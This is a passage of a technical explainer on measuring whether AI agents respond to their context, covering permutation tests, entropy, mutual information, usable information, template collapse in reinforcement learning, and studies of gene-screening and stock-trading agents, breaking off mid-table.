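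Suppose the agent restarts in 9 of 10 runs when the evaluator only rewords an alert. When an edit of similar length shows that the errors began just after an update, the agent restarts in only 3 of 10 runs and rolls back the update in the other 7. If the evaluator randomly reassigns the 20 results to the two versions of the alert, a difference of at least 6 restarts in either direction appears only about 2% of the time. The edit therefore probably had more effect than rewording alone, and the 7 rollbacks show that the agent moved towards the right action.

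## Why entropy and diversity do not show context use

Swaps, edits and rewordings all require new runs of the agent. Measuring how varied its actions are takes much less work, because the evaluator can use existing logs. But variety alone doesn't show whether the agent is responding to events, because its actions may also vary by chance. An agent that restarts the server every time looks suspicious and one that uses all four of its actions looks responsive, even though the second may be choosing at random.

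### Splitting the entropy of an agent's actions

The usual measure of variety is entropy. For an agent that takes action *a* with overall frequency P(a), it is

H(A) = −Σ P(a) × log₂ P(a), summed over the actions.

An agent that always takes the same action has an action entropy of 0 bits. One that takes each of four actions a quarter of the time has 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. The reader and the sampler have the same action frequencies, so both have an entropy of 1.53 bits.

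*Conditional entropy*, written H(A|X), is the variety that remains when the event X stays the same. To measure it, the evaluator runs the agent many times on one alert, calculates the entropy of those actions, and averages the results over all the alerts. Mutual information is the rest of the entropy:

H(A) = I(X;A) + H(A|X).

The reader always gives the same response to a given alert, so all 1.53 bits of its entropy are mutual information between alert and response. The sampler's responses vary as much over a hundred runs on one alert as over one run on each of a hundred alerts, so its mutual information is zero and all of its 1.53 bits are conditional entropy.

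Low conditional entropy alone does not show context use any more than high action entropy does. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in selecting human demonstrations for a robot to learn from. Predictable demonstrations are easier to imitate, but a demonstrator who made the same movement in every situation would be the most predictable of all. The paper therefore also looks for high action entropy. Subtracting conditional entropy from action entropy gives the mutual information. Policies trained on the selected demonstrations did 5% to 10% better on RoboMimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks.

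### Raising the temperature

Raising a model's temperature is the easiest way to make its actions more varied. If each action is a single token, doubling the temperature replaces each action's probability with its square root, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This raises the sampler's action entropy from 1.53 to 1.87 bits, but its mutual information stays at zero.

The effect is worse for an agent that reads the log. Suppose it gives the right action a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its action entropy is 1.65 bits, of which 1.03 are mutual information. Doubling the temperature lowers its accuracy to 63% and its mutual information to 0.35 bits, but raises its action entropy to 1.88 bits. An evaluator who tracked only action entropy might think the agent had become more responsive.

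A correct agent can also have low action entropy. On a night when 95 of 100 alerts need a restart and 5 need escalation, the reader has an action entropy of 0.29 bits. The sampler still has an entropy of 1.53 bits and is right 58% of the time. Since mutual information can't exceed action entropy, even a perfect agent would score no more than 0.29 bits that night. Scores in bits are therefore hard to compare between test sets with different answer frequencies.

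Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether extra variety was useful in itself. They trained Qwen3 models to use a command line, first on recorded sessions and then by reinforcement learning. Models trained on recordings normally learn to predict only the agent's commands, but they also trained some models to predict the terminal's responses.

At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on both solved 24 of 89 unfamiliar tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21 for the model trained only on commands. Its single-attempt success rate was slightly lower (11.0% against 12.3%). Its entropy was higher, which might have explained the additional tasks, since more varied attempts are more likely to include one that succeeds by chance.

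To check this, Zhang and colleagues raised the commands-only model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which gave both models the same entropy. Its success rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and it solved no new tasks. Models trained by another method had the highest entropy but also solved fewer tasks than the leading model. The evidence is modest because the lead was only three tasks, but the check is easy to run and can be applied to any claim that an agent benefits from being more varied.

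The location of the extra entropy may explain the result. Both models had similar entropy over the first few tokens of a command. The model trained on the terminal's responses had higher entropy later in the command, in the options and file paths. Raising the temperature, by contrast, increases entropy throughout the command, including where only one choice is sensible.

### Varied behaviour that ignores the event

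Counting distinct actions or sequences has the same weakness as entropy. An agent that handles each of 100 alerts in three steps, choosing every step at random from four actions, will produce about 51 different sequences. An agent that reads the alerts and follows the right three-step procedure for each of four faults will produce four. The count of distinct search routes in Bae and colleagues' household experiment therefore measures how repetitive an agent was, not how well it responded to what it found.

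*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes several entropy measures for monitoring agents and gives each more than one possible interpretation. Low action entropy may indicate focus or rigidity, and high action entropy may indicate exploration or indecision. Arigbabu therefore treats the values as "telemetry", not as scores. A sudden change in them is a reason to inspect the logs, which seems the right way to use them.

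Ranking agent designs by entropy would mislead. In simulated logs from four designs, the one with the most varied sequences of steps (1.89 bits) succeeded in 61% of runs, while one with less varied sequences (1.53 bits) succeeded in 72%.

Arigbabu also compared two versions of an agent that writes study plans, built with different software and language models. Both had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, and neither showed any variation in its sequence of steps. The recording format caused both results by reducing every run to the same five planning steps, since five equally frequent actions always give 2.32 bits. An agent that wrote the same plan for every student would have produced the same numbers.

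Information gain, another of the proposed measures, doesn't show context use either, though it sounds closer to it. It is the agent's uncertainty about its hypotheses before it gathers evidence, minus its uncertainty afterwards. A server agent might begin every alert considering four faults equally likely and always end up certain that the memory is exhausted. It would gain 2 bits per alert whatever the log contained.

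Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) found in *Interaction Theater* that comments on Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, varied widely but had little relevance. They measured variety by compressing pairs of comments by the same agent, since repetitive pairs compress well. Of the agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% varied their output strongly from post to post.

The researchers then compared the words in each comment with those in the post it appeared under and in ten random posts. In 65% of cases, the comment shared no more vocabulary with its own post than with the random ones. Different wording explains only part of this. Among comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were clearly related to it in meaning.

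The 65% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because half of the comments were no longer than about 22 tokens and a short reply has little room to repeat a post's words. Some agents may also have been instructed to advertise something, in which case ignoring the post was not a failure. Direct replies to other comments were more relevant. Only 27% of them shared no content words with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments made directly under posts.

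### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, applied the entropy identity to the reasoning that agents write during reinforcement learning. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on tasks such as web shopping, math problems and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In their version of the identity, X is everything the model has received or written before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning without the action:

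H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Developers often monitor entropy during training as a sign of stability, usually by estimating H(Z|X). Wang and colleagues found that H(Z|X) can stay high while I(X;Z) falls towards zero. The model's reasoning then differs between attempts at the same task but would fit any other task just as well, which they call *template collapse*. For example, a server agent might write "I should choose the safest option" on one attempt and "Let me consider the state of the service" on the next, though neither sentence relates to the alert.

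The researchers distinguish four regimes:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning does not depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between attempts at the same prompt | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Hardly varies between attempts | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

If we apply the same categories to actions, the sampler falls under template collapse, the constant agent under low-entropy collapse, and the reader under compressed reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the last as too deterministic and prefer diverse reasoning, which makes sense for a model that still has to explore during training. For a server agent that is always right, varying its actions would only add mistakes.

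There are far too many possible reasoning texts to count how often each occurs. The researchers therefore test whether a text can be matched to the prompt that produced it:

1. Take a batch of prompts and several reasoning texts that the model wrote for each.
2. For every text, calculate how probable the model finds it after each prompt in the batch.
3. Count how often the text is most probable after its own prompt.

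The share of correct matches is the *retrieval accuracy*. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, matches are correct only by chance, at a rate of 1/64 (about 1.6%) for a batch of 64 prompts and 12.5% for the batches of 8 used in most of the training runs. A finer measure compares a text's log-probability after its own prompt with the log of its average probability over all the prompts. The difference approaches zero when reasoning collapses into templates. Both measures reuse texts from training, so they don't need a second model or extra runs.

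When Wang and colleagues trained without a countermeasure, retrieval accuracy began to fall before the success rate did, while H(Z|X) stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best-performing mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, and the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. They conclude that higher entropy goes with lower success, but correlations this weak are hardly different from zero. The +0.39 correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from the researchers' own countermeasure, which varied between runs and tended to raise both mutual information and task success.

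### Tasks that teach the model nothing

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earned more than the average for that task. If every attempt at a puzzle fails in the same way, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

Other parts of the training update continue regardless. One penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, and another rewards it for keeping its output varied. Neither depends on whether the reasoning suits the prompt. The part that does depend on the task has an upper limit:

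size of the task update ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards for that prompt),

where C reflects how strongly the model's parameters affect the probabilities of its attempts. When the variance is small, the general pressures dominate and can gradually erase the differences between prompts.

The reward for variety can make outputs depend less on the prompt. Since I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), mutual information falls whenever variety among outputs for the same prompt grows more than variety overall. The researchers also prove that if a model uses a fixed mixture of templates for a fraction α of its output, mutual information falls by at least that fraction. The loss can be much larger. Suppose a server agent reads a random half of its alerts and acts like the sampler on the rest. Its action entropy stays at 1.53 bits and it is right 71% of the time, but its mutual information drops from 1.53 to 0.36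 bits.

To test their explanation, the researchers ranked Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. From the highest quarter to the lowest, the models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the puzzles. We would expect some decline even without template collapse, because a model can learn little from a prompt on which all its attempts do equally well. The fall in the mutual information measure, from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, is more specific evidence. Entropy showed no consistent trend.

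The proposed remedy is therefore to rank the prompts by reward variance at each training step and keep only the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With a standard training algorithm, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. It made almost no difference on two sets of math problems that the model already solved more than 90% of the time. The average over the tasks improved for every model and algorithm tested, although some individual results got slightly worse. When FrozenLake was almost entirely random, the benefit disappeared, presumably because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

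However, a separate comparison of filters on Sokoban shows that more dependence on the prompt doesn't guarantee better performance. Without a filter, the model reached 17% success and 54% retrieval accuracy. Filtering by output length raised retrieval accuracy to 91%, but success was 16%. The most successful filter kept every prompt with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance. With it, the model reached 45% success but only 36% retrieval accuracy.

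All these measurements are of the reasoning text, so they are only indirect evidence about actions. If an agent copied each alert's serial number into its reasoning, an evaluator could easily match the text to the alert, whatever the agent did next. Another agent might write the same sentence every time and still act correctly, because it generates the action from the prompt as well as the reasoning. I(X;A) measures the actions directly, and it is easier to estimate in one respect because there are only a few possible actions to count.

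### Estimating mutual information from few runs

Estimating mutual information by counting actions can make the sampler appear to use context. Suppose an evaluator runs the sampler once on each of the 100 alerts. The simplest estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Because each alert has only one recorded action, that action appears to have a probability of 100%, and the conditional entropy appears to be zero. The estimated mutual information for the sampler is then about 1.53 bits, the same as for the reader.

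With ten runs per alert, the error is smaller but doesn't disappear. The sampler might by luck restart eight times on one alert and only four on another, and the estimate would include this difference as if it were a response to the alerts. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test whether a neuron responds differently to different stimuli. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* describes how a neuron that fires at random can look selective when there are few trials.

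If the actions don't depend on the events at all, the average error is approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n × ln 2) bits,

where r is the number of events, s the number of actions and n the total number of runs. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives this formula in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For 100 alerts, four actions and 1,000 runs, it gives 0.21 bits. An exact calculation for the sampler gives 0.24 bits.

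Subtracting this error works only if there are enough runs. With one run per alert, the formula estimates the error at 2.14 bits, and subtracting that would leave the sampler with −0.61 bits, which is impossible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found the same failure in neural networks, where the correction produced values as low as −3.2 bits.

The number of runs needed depends on the number of possible actions. In a simulation in the neuroscience paper *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP*, the simple estimate needed about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response, but better corrections reduced this to about 3. For four actions, the same ratios would mean 400 and 12 runs per alert. *SynAct* (2026), which measures how much an agent's action at a given point affects the final outcome, excludes actions with too few runs and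 scores a decision only if at least two actions remain.

It is safer to compare the estimate with estimates from shuffled data, as in the permutation test for swapped logs, but using mutual information instead of the number of matches. With ten runs per alert, the shuffled estimates average about 0.24 bits. The sampler's real estimate will be close to this, so it provides no evidence that the sampler responds to alerts. The reader's estimate of 1.53 bits is far higher. With one run per alert, every shuffle gives exactly the same value as the real data for both agents, so the estimate cannot show whether actions depend on alerts.

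Some researchers subtract the average shuffled value from the estimate. This works well when there is little real dependence but underestimates strong dependence. The reader's estimate is already correct at ten runs per alert, and subtracting 0.24 would reduce it to 1.29 bits. The toolbox paper reports that this method causes severe underestimation, while *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* found only slight underestimation. The shuffled values work better as a threshold. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, for example, counts a result as significant only if it exceeds the highest of 100 shuffled values.

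If new runs are too expensive, the evaluator can group the alerts by the action they require and estimate the mutual information between the *correct* action and the agent's action. This leaves only four groups, and the expected error for 100 single runs is about 0.06 bits.

Comparing outputs within a batch, as Wang and colleagues do, also avoids the need to count repeated actions, but the resulting estimate, when computed over whole texts, cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of prompts. That limit is 3 bits for a batch of 8 and 6 bits for a batch of 64. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) notes the same limit for a widely used estimator of this kind. A small batch can therefore show that reasoning depends on the prompt, but not how much of the prompt's detail it reflects.

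### Dependence without correctness

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not show that an agent uses the right information. The identifier agent relies on the serial number, yet it has the full 1.53 bits. Grouping the alerts by correct action reveals this problem, because the mutual information between the correct action and the agent's action is zero.

An agent could also read the log correctly and still choose the wrong action. For example, a *cross-wired agent* might escalate when it should restart, wait when it should escalate, roll back when it should wait and restart when it should roll back. It is never right, but anyone who knows the correct action can predict exactly what it will do.

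| Agent | Action entropy | Mutual information with the event | Mutual information with the correct action | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits | 100% |
| Sampler | 1.53 bits | 0 | 0 | 42.5% |
| Constant agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Identifier agent | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits | 0 | 42.5% |
| Cross-wired agent | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits | 0% |

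Mutual information measures how predictable one thing is from another, so it can be as high for an agent that is consistently wrong as for one that is consistently right. Neither mutual information column shows which part of the context the agent used, so the evaluator still has to edit individual details of the context to find out.

### Usable information

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. If the server's logs arrived encrypted, their mutual information with the correct action would not change, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But a server agent would get no help from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define the information in an input relative to a family of models, V, that might use it:

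I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here Y is the answer to predict, such as the correct action, and ∅ is an empty input. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average error any model in the family can achieve without the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the input. The error on one case is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the true answer, so the difference between the two averages is in bits. Processing an input cannot increase its mutual information with the answer, but it can increase the usable information, for example by decrypting a log or picking out the relevant line from thousands.

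Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a practical procedure. They train one copy of a model on the inputs and answers. They train another on the same answers with an empty string in place of every input, so it can learn only the answer frequencies. They then test both copies on new cases.

The procedure also gives a score for each case:

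score = log₂ (probability of the right answer with the input / probability of the right answer with an empty input).

In the alert example, the copy trained without inputs would learn to predict restart with 60% probability and roll-back with 5%. If the other copy gives roll-back 80% when that is correct, it scores log₂(80/5) = 4 bits. Giving restart 80% when that is correct scores only 0.42 bits, because the base rate already made restart likely. If it gives roll-back only 2% when that is correct, it scores −1.32 bits, so on this alert the base rates alone would have given a better prediction than it made with the log.

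A model that always assigns the right action 80% probability averages 1.21 bits out of a possible 1.53, and one that repeats the base rates averages zero. Usable information assumes the best model in a family, so it measures how much that kind of model could gain from the alerts. It is never negative, because the best model can always ignore its input. To assess one agent, the evaluator can compute the score from that agent's own probabilities. A confident version of the cross-wired agent that assigned the right action only 1% probability each time would average −5.1 bits, so this score distinguishes it from the reader, which mutual information could not do.

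This score requires good estimates of the agent's probabilities. If an agent never rolls back in ten runs, its observed frequency of rolling back is zero, and its score on an alert that calls for a rollback is minus infinity. The evaluator therefore has to take the probabilities directly from the model or add a small amount to every count.

Scoring probabilities can reveal a problem before accuracy does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for too long on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models became less certain of the right answers well before they started giving wrong ones. Usable information dropped to its lowest level while accuracy on new cases had declined only slightly.

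A positive score can still come from a shortcut. In a data set for detecting hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, an early language model, could use to predict the labels. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of the score that measures how much the full input adds when the model already has a chosen feature. For a server agent, that feature might be the type of server, and the result would serve the same purpose as a comparison with a coarse-feature baseline.

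The lowest-scoring cases can also reveal errors in the test itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the sentences in a grammar test on which the model's score was most negative and found that some had the wrong label.

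## Evidence from agents that run experiments and trade stocks

Some language agents choose laboratory experiments and others trade shares. A biology agent should use the latest results to choose its next experiments, and a trading agent should use the news to decide what to buy. Either agent could take a shortcut by relying instead on what its model may have learned in training about which genes tend to matter or which companies did well.

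### Shuffling the results of experiments

Biologists find out which genes affect a property of a cell by switching off one gene at a time and measuring the effect. A gene whose effect passes a set threshold is a *hit*. Testing every gene is expensive, so *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that picks a batch of genes, sees the results and picks the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent predicted relevant genes 21% better on average than statistical methods trained for the task.

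Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the results contributed to this success. They ran the agent on five completed screens of more than 18,000 genes each, with five rounds of 128 genes. One version of the agent received the true results after each round. The other received randomly reassigned results, so its context still contained hits and misses but no longer showed which genes they belonged to. The table gives the average number of hits over the five screens.

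| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the agents were insensitive to feedback and chose genes from prior knowledge. This fits Claude well, which found far more than the 30.3 hits from random picks and did equally well when given false results. Qwen did no better than random picks, so it benefited from neither feedback nor prior knowledge.

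Uninformative experiments can't explain the agent's failure, because a better method could use the true results. The researchers gave a standard statistical algorithm the same results, along with Qwen's internal representations of the genes. The algorithm found more hits than the Qwen agent in all five screens, and 54 on average.

### Studies that found an effect

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the shuffling test with a newer model and found the opposite. Their agent searched about 8,000 genes for those that change a given feature of cell images, choosing 100 genes in each of ten rounds. They ran every condition ten times on each of ten features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true results, 20.4 with no results and 18.4 with shuffled results, compared with 11.0 when genes were picked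 at random.

False results were sometimes worse for the agent than no results. On one feature, it found 43.1 hits with true results, 17.0 with none and 12.5 with shuffled ones, because the shuffled results led it to pursue families of genes that only appeared to contain hits. The agent could be misled in this way only if it was using its results.

However, the researchers' software helped the model find the pattern. Related genes often have names that begin with the same letters, and the software counted the most common beginnings among the hits and added them to the prompt. It did the same for the agent with shuffled results, so the comparison between true and shuffled results is fair. But the gain is due to the model and software together.

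Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, used a different control on 20 gene screens. They kept the list of already tested genes in the context but removed the labels marking each as a hit or a miss. Their score, the enrichment factor, is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random picks.

| Model | With labels | Without labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
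| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did worse without labels. Their results are not independent, because they faced the same 20 screens, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all five. The drops were small. Without seeing any experimental results, Gemini still found more than four times as many hits as random picks. Most of its score came from its knowledge of biology and the description of the screen.

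### Changing the next choice

All these studies counted hits at the end of a search, whereas Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, looked at the agent's next choice. Their agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose settings for retraining a neural network that simulates simple waves and flows. It had 20 trials and saw each trial's error before proposing the next.

The researchers went back to three points in each of 18 searches, reassigned the errors among the settings already tried and asked the model for one new proposal. As a control, they kept every error with its own settings but rewrote the numbers, for example changing 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. They measured how far each new proposal was from the original one:

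distance = (sum of differences in 8 numerical settings + number of 4 categorical settings that changed) / 12,

with each numerical difference scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing one categorical setting, such as the type of training schedule, therefore adds 1/12, or 0.083.

Reassigning the errors moved the proposal 0.085 further than rewriting them did (95% interval 0.073 to 0.108), and the difference was positive in all 18 searches. Rewriting had no more effect than rerunning the same prompt, even though it changed more characters than reassignment did. The model was evidently responding to which settings had produced which errors.

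This shows that the agent's proposals depend on its context, but not that they change in the right direction. Chan and Mora Jimenez say that the new proposals need not be rational or lead to better results. The agent beat random search in all 36 comparisons, but much of that lead may have come from prior knowledge. Its first proposal, made before it had seen any errors, was typically better than about 92% of the random settings.

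Repeated feedback can also fail to improve the final score. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model adjusted how a prediction model was trained on laboratory measurements. Consulting it repeatedly with fresh reports had no detectable advantage over asking for one recommendation. The full system also did no better than random adjustments (difference in ranking score −0.008, 95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). A later search found settings that raised the same score by 0.072 over the starting settings, so there was room for feedback to help.

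### Staying close to what is in the context

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the shuffling result. They tested five models on seven data sets, including some on chemical reactions and proteins. The models kept choosing candidates that resembled those already in their context, even though 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. How strongly a model said it wanted to explore had no detectable relation to how new its choices were.

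Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness". Shuffling the labels leaves the same candidates in the context, so an agent that stays close to those candidates may search in much the same places whether the labels are true or shuffled. Such an agent would be using the candidates in its context but not their labels.

As a test, they removed the list of earlier experiments and let the agent learn from the results only through a statistical tool. The agent made more adventurous choices, but any effect on performance was too uncertain to detect. The list therefore affects how the agent searches, but the test can't separate the effect of the candidates from that of their results, because removing the list took both out of the context.

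The same study found that models overreact to new results. A consistent reasoner's current beliefs should not predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it could predict that the next result would make it more optimistic, it would already be more optimistic. Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and their choices, and found that strong beliefs tended to weaken, and weak ones to strengthen, more than they should. The largest swing came after the first batch of results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply hold on to their priors.

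### Which explanations the evidence supports

The age of the models probably explains part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues tested models released in 2024, while the five models that lost performance without labels all date from 2026. Wainrib and colleagues also ran their agent with the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and true results raised its hits only from 20.1 to 21.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

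When Sonnet 4.5 had results in its context, about 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, and software replaced them with random genes. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was about 9%. The older model may have understood the results but been unable to turn them into valid choices. The newer model also differs in knowledge and reasoning, so comparing the two can't establish which ability mattered.

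Whether the control shuffles results or omits them explains much less. False labels should hurt an agent that believes them at least as much as missing labels do, so shuffling should have the larger effect. Wainrib and colleagues' data fit this, since the agent with true results found 10.9 more hits than the one with shuffled results and 8.9 more than the one with none. But Gupta and colleagues used shuffling and found no effect, while Edwards and colleagues used omission and found a loss, which is the reverse of what the difference between the controls would predict. Context-stickiness doesn't explain this either, because both controls leave the tested genes in the context.

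Gupta and colleagues showed that true results didn't improve performance, which is a narrower finding than insensitivity to feedback. An agent could choose entirely different genes after seeing false results and still find the same number of hits, so an unchanged total is weak evidence that its choices were unchanged. To test whether feedback affects those choices, an evaluator could replay a single round with true and shuffled labels and count how many of the chosen genes overlap. Repeated runs of the same prompt would show how much the choices vary by chance.

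The choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation, since Wainrib and Edwards also counted hits and found effects. But Gupta and colleagues could have missed a small benefit. Claude Opus 4.8's 8% loss without labels would be about four hits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with true and shuffled results differed by up to six hits on a single screen, where the shuffled results gave the higher score, and each score was an average of only five runs. Gupta and colleagues' agents also had only four rounds to apply what they had learned, compared with nine in the later studies. The team would have been much less likely to miss a benefit as large as the one for Sonnet 4.6, which found 59% more hits with true results than with shuffled ones.

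Current models probably do use experimental results, but the results usually add only modestly to what the models knew beforehand. The large gain for Sonnet 4.6 may depend on data in which related genes behave alike and on a prompt that points this out. Edwards and colleagues gave their models no such hint and found much smaller gains.

### Trading with and without news

Financial news allows a similar test, because a trading agent can read each headline carefully and still have no advantage over other investors. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replayed the US stock market's crash and recovery in 2020, its long fall in 2022 and its rise in 2026. After every fifth trading day, an agent could buy or sell any of 56 large stocks. Its prompt contained price indicators, up to three recent headlines per stock and a score for how positive the stock's news was.

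The study covers 91 runs of six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. It does not include the largest models available.

The agents' returns alone would say little about skill, since anyone who holds shares in a rising market makes money. Wang therefore splits each run's return into parts:

return above cash = alpha + (market exposure × market return) + similar terms for company size, growth and momentum.

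*Beta* is the market exposure, and *alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the exposures would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Llama traded too little to analyse, but the other five models were all more likely to buy stocks with positive news. A model typically bought a given stock on about 3% of decision days. Raising the news score by one standard deviation added 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points to this rate, depending on the model and whether it was given company names.

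Wang tested whether the news helped by rerunning GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with changed prompts. One set of runs had no news. In another, each stock that had news received another company's news instead, with the name in the headline changed to match. The agents saw aliases instead of real company names and traded all three periods with three random seeds each, which gives 18 pairs of runs per comparison. The table shows how the changed runs differed from the normal ones, with 95% intervals.

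| Change | Total return (percentage points) | Average five-day return per decision, relative to the market (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No news | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's news | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

The total returns are too noisy to rule out that the news was useful, since they are consistent with a loss of five points from swapping the news. The returns per decision are more precise. Reading the right news improved the average decision's five-day return by less than 0.1 percentage points, if at all.

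News may have reduced risk slightly. The worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without news (interval 0.2 to 1.5) and 0.6 points larger with another company's news (−0.4 to 1.4). The second interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the content of the news mattered.

Wang also compared every decision with a coarse-feature baseline that kept the day, the sector and the choice to buy or sell but picked the stock at random. Against 1,000 random versions of each run, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Four or five runs would be expected in each group by chance, so a few lucky runs could easily have been mistaken for skilled ones.

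### Acting on information and profiting from it

These agents acted on their context. Their purchases tracked the news score, and they cited news as a reason for 29% of their decisions. They also followed instructions. Adding a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced the share of its portfolio that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs.

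Their choices gained nothing because the news score barely predicted returns. Its rank correlation with a stock's return relative to the market over the next five days was 0.004. If a stock's five-day return typically differs from the market's by about 4%, a score one standard deviation higher would predict only about 0.004 × 4%, or 0.016%, of extra return. Each simulated trade cost at least 0.05%, so an agent that bought stocks by perfectly following this score alone would still have lost money.

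An evaluator who judged these agents only by their profits might conclude that they ignored the news. They resemble the identifier agent from the earlier examples, whose actions depended on the event but not on anything that determined the right action. A serial number is obviously irrelevant to a server fault, but it takes market data to discover that a headline is useless by the time an agent can trade on it.

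An agent can also fail to profit because it misreads useful information. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs to know whether another method can profit from the same context.

| What is happening | Swapping the information changes the agent's actions | Another method profits from the information |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores useful information | No | Yes |
| The agent acts on useless information | Yes | No |
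| The agent misreads useful information | Yes | Yes |

The statistical algorithm in Gupta and colleagues' study provides this second check for experiments. It benefited from the true results, so the agents were either ignoring or misreading them. For the trading agents, no feature in the prompt had a statistically significant correlation with the next five days' return, which suggests that the information was useless. But that check tested each feature separately, so it can't rule out that a combination of features was useful.

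The agents' trading during the 2020 crash looks more like a misreading of the market. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They clearly responded to the falling market, and they missed much of the rebound as a result. But selling would have been right if prices had kept falling, so this single crash can't show whether the agents read the market poorly or were only unlucky.

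### Earnings announcements and bad news

Individual stocks often rise or fall sharply around company news, so an agent might have an advantage there that doesn't show in a whole portfolio's results. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested five models on two kinds of event. Before each of 598 earnings announcements, an agent could bet on whether the stock would rise or fall relative to the market. After each of 409 days when a stock fell at least 3% amid bad news, it could buy the stock and hold it for 20 trading days, bet on a further fall or do nothing.

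For the falls, Wang compared the agents with a long list of controls:

| Control | What it does | What an agent shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy every drop | Buys after all 409 falls | It can tell good purchases from bad ones |
| Never buy | Holds nothing | Its purchases are worth making at all |
| Event-type rule | Buys only after earnings or analyst-rating news | It uses more than the kind of news |
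| Logistic regression | Predicts from event type, price moves and headline counts | It adds something to simple statistics |
| One-call agent | Reads the headlines and decides in one step | Step-by-step analysis helps |
| Random same-sector stocks | Replaces each purchase with another stock that day | It picks the right company |
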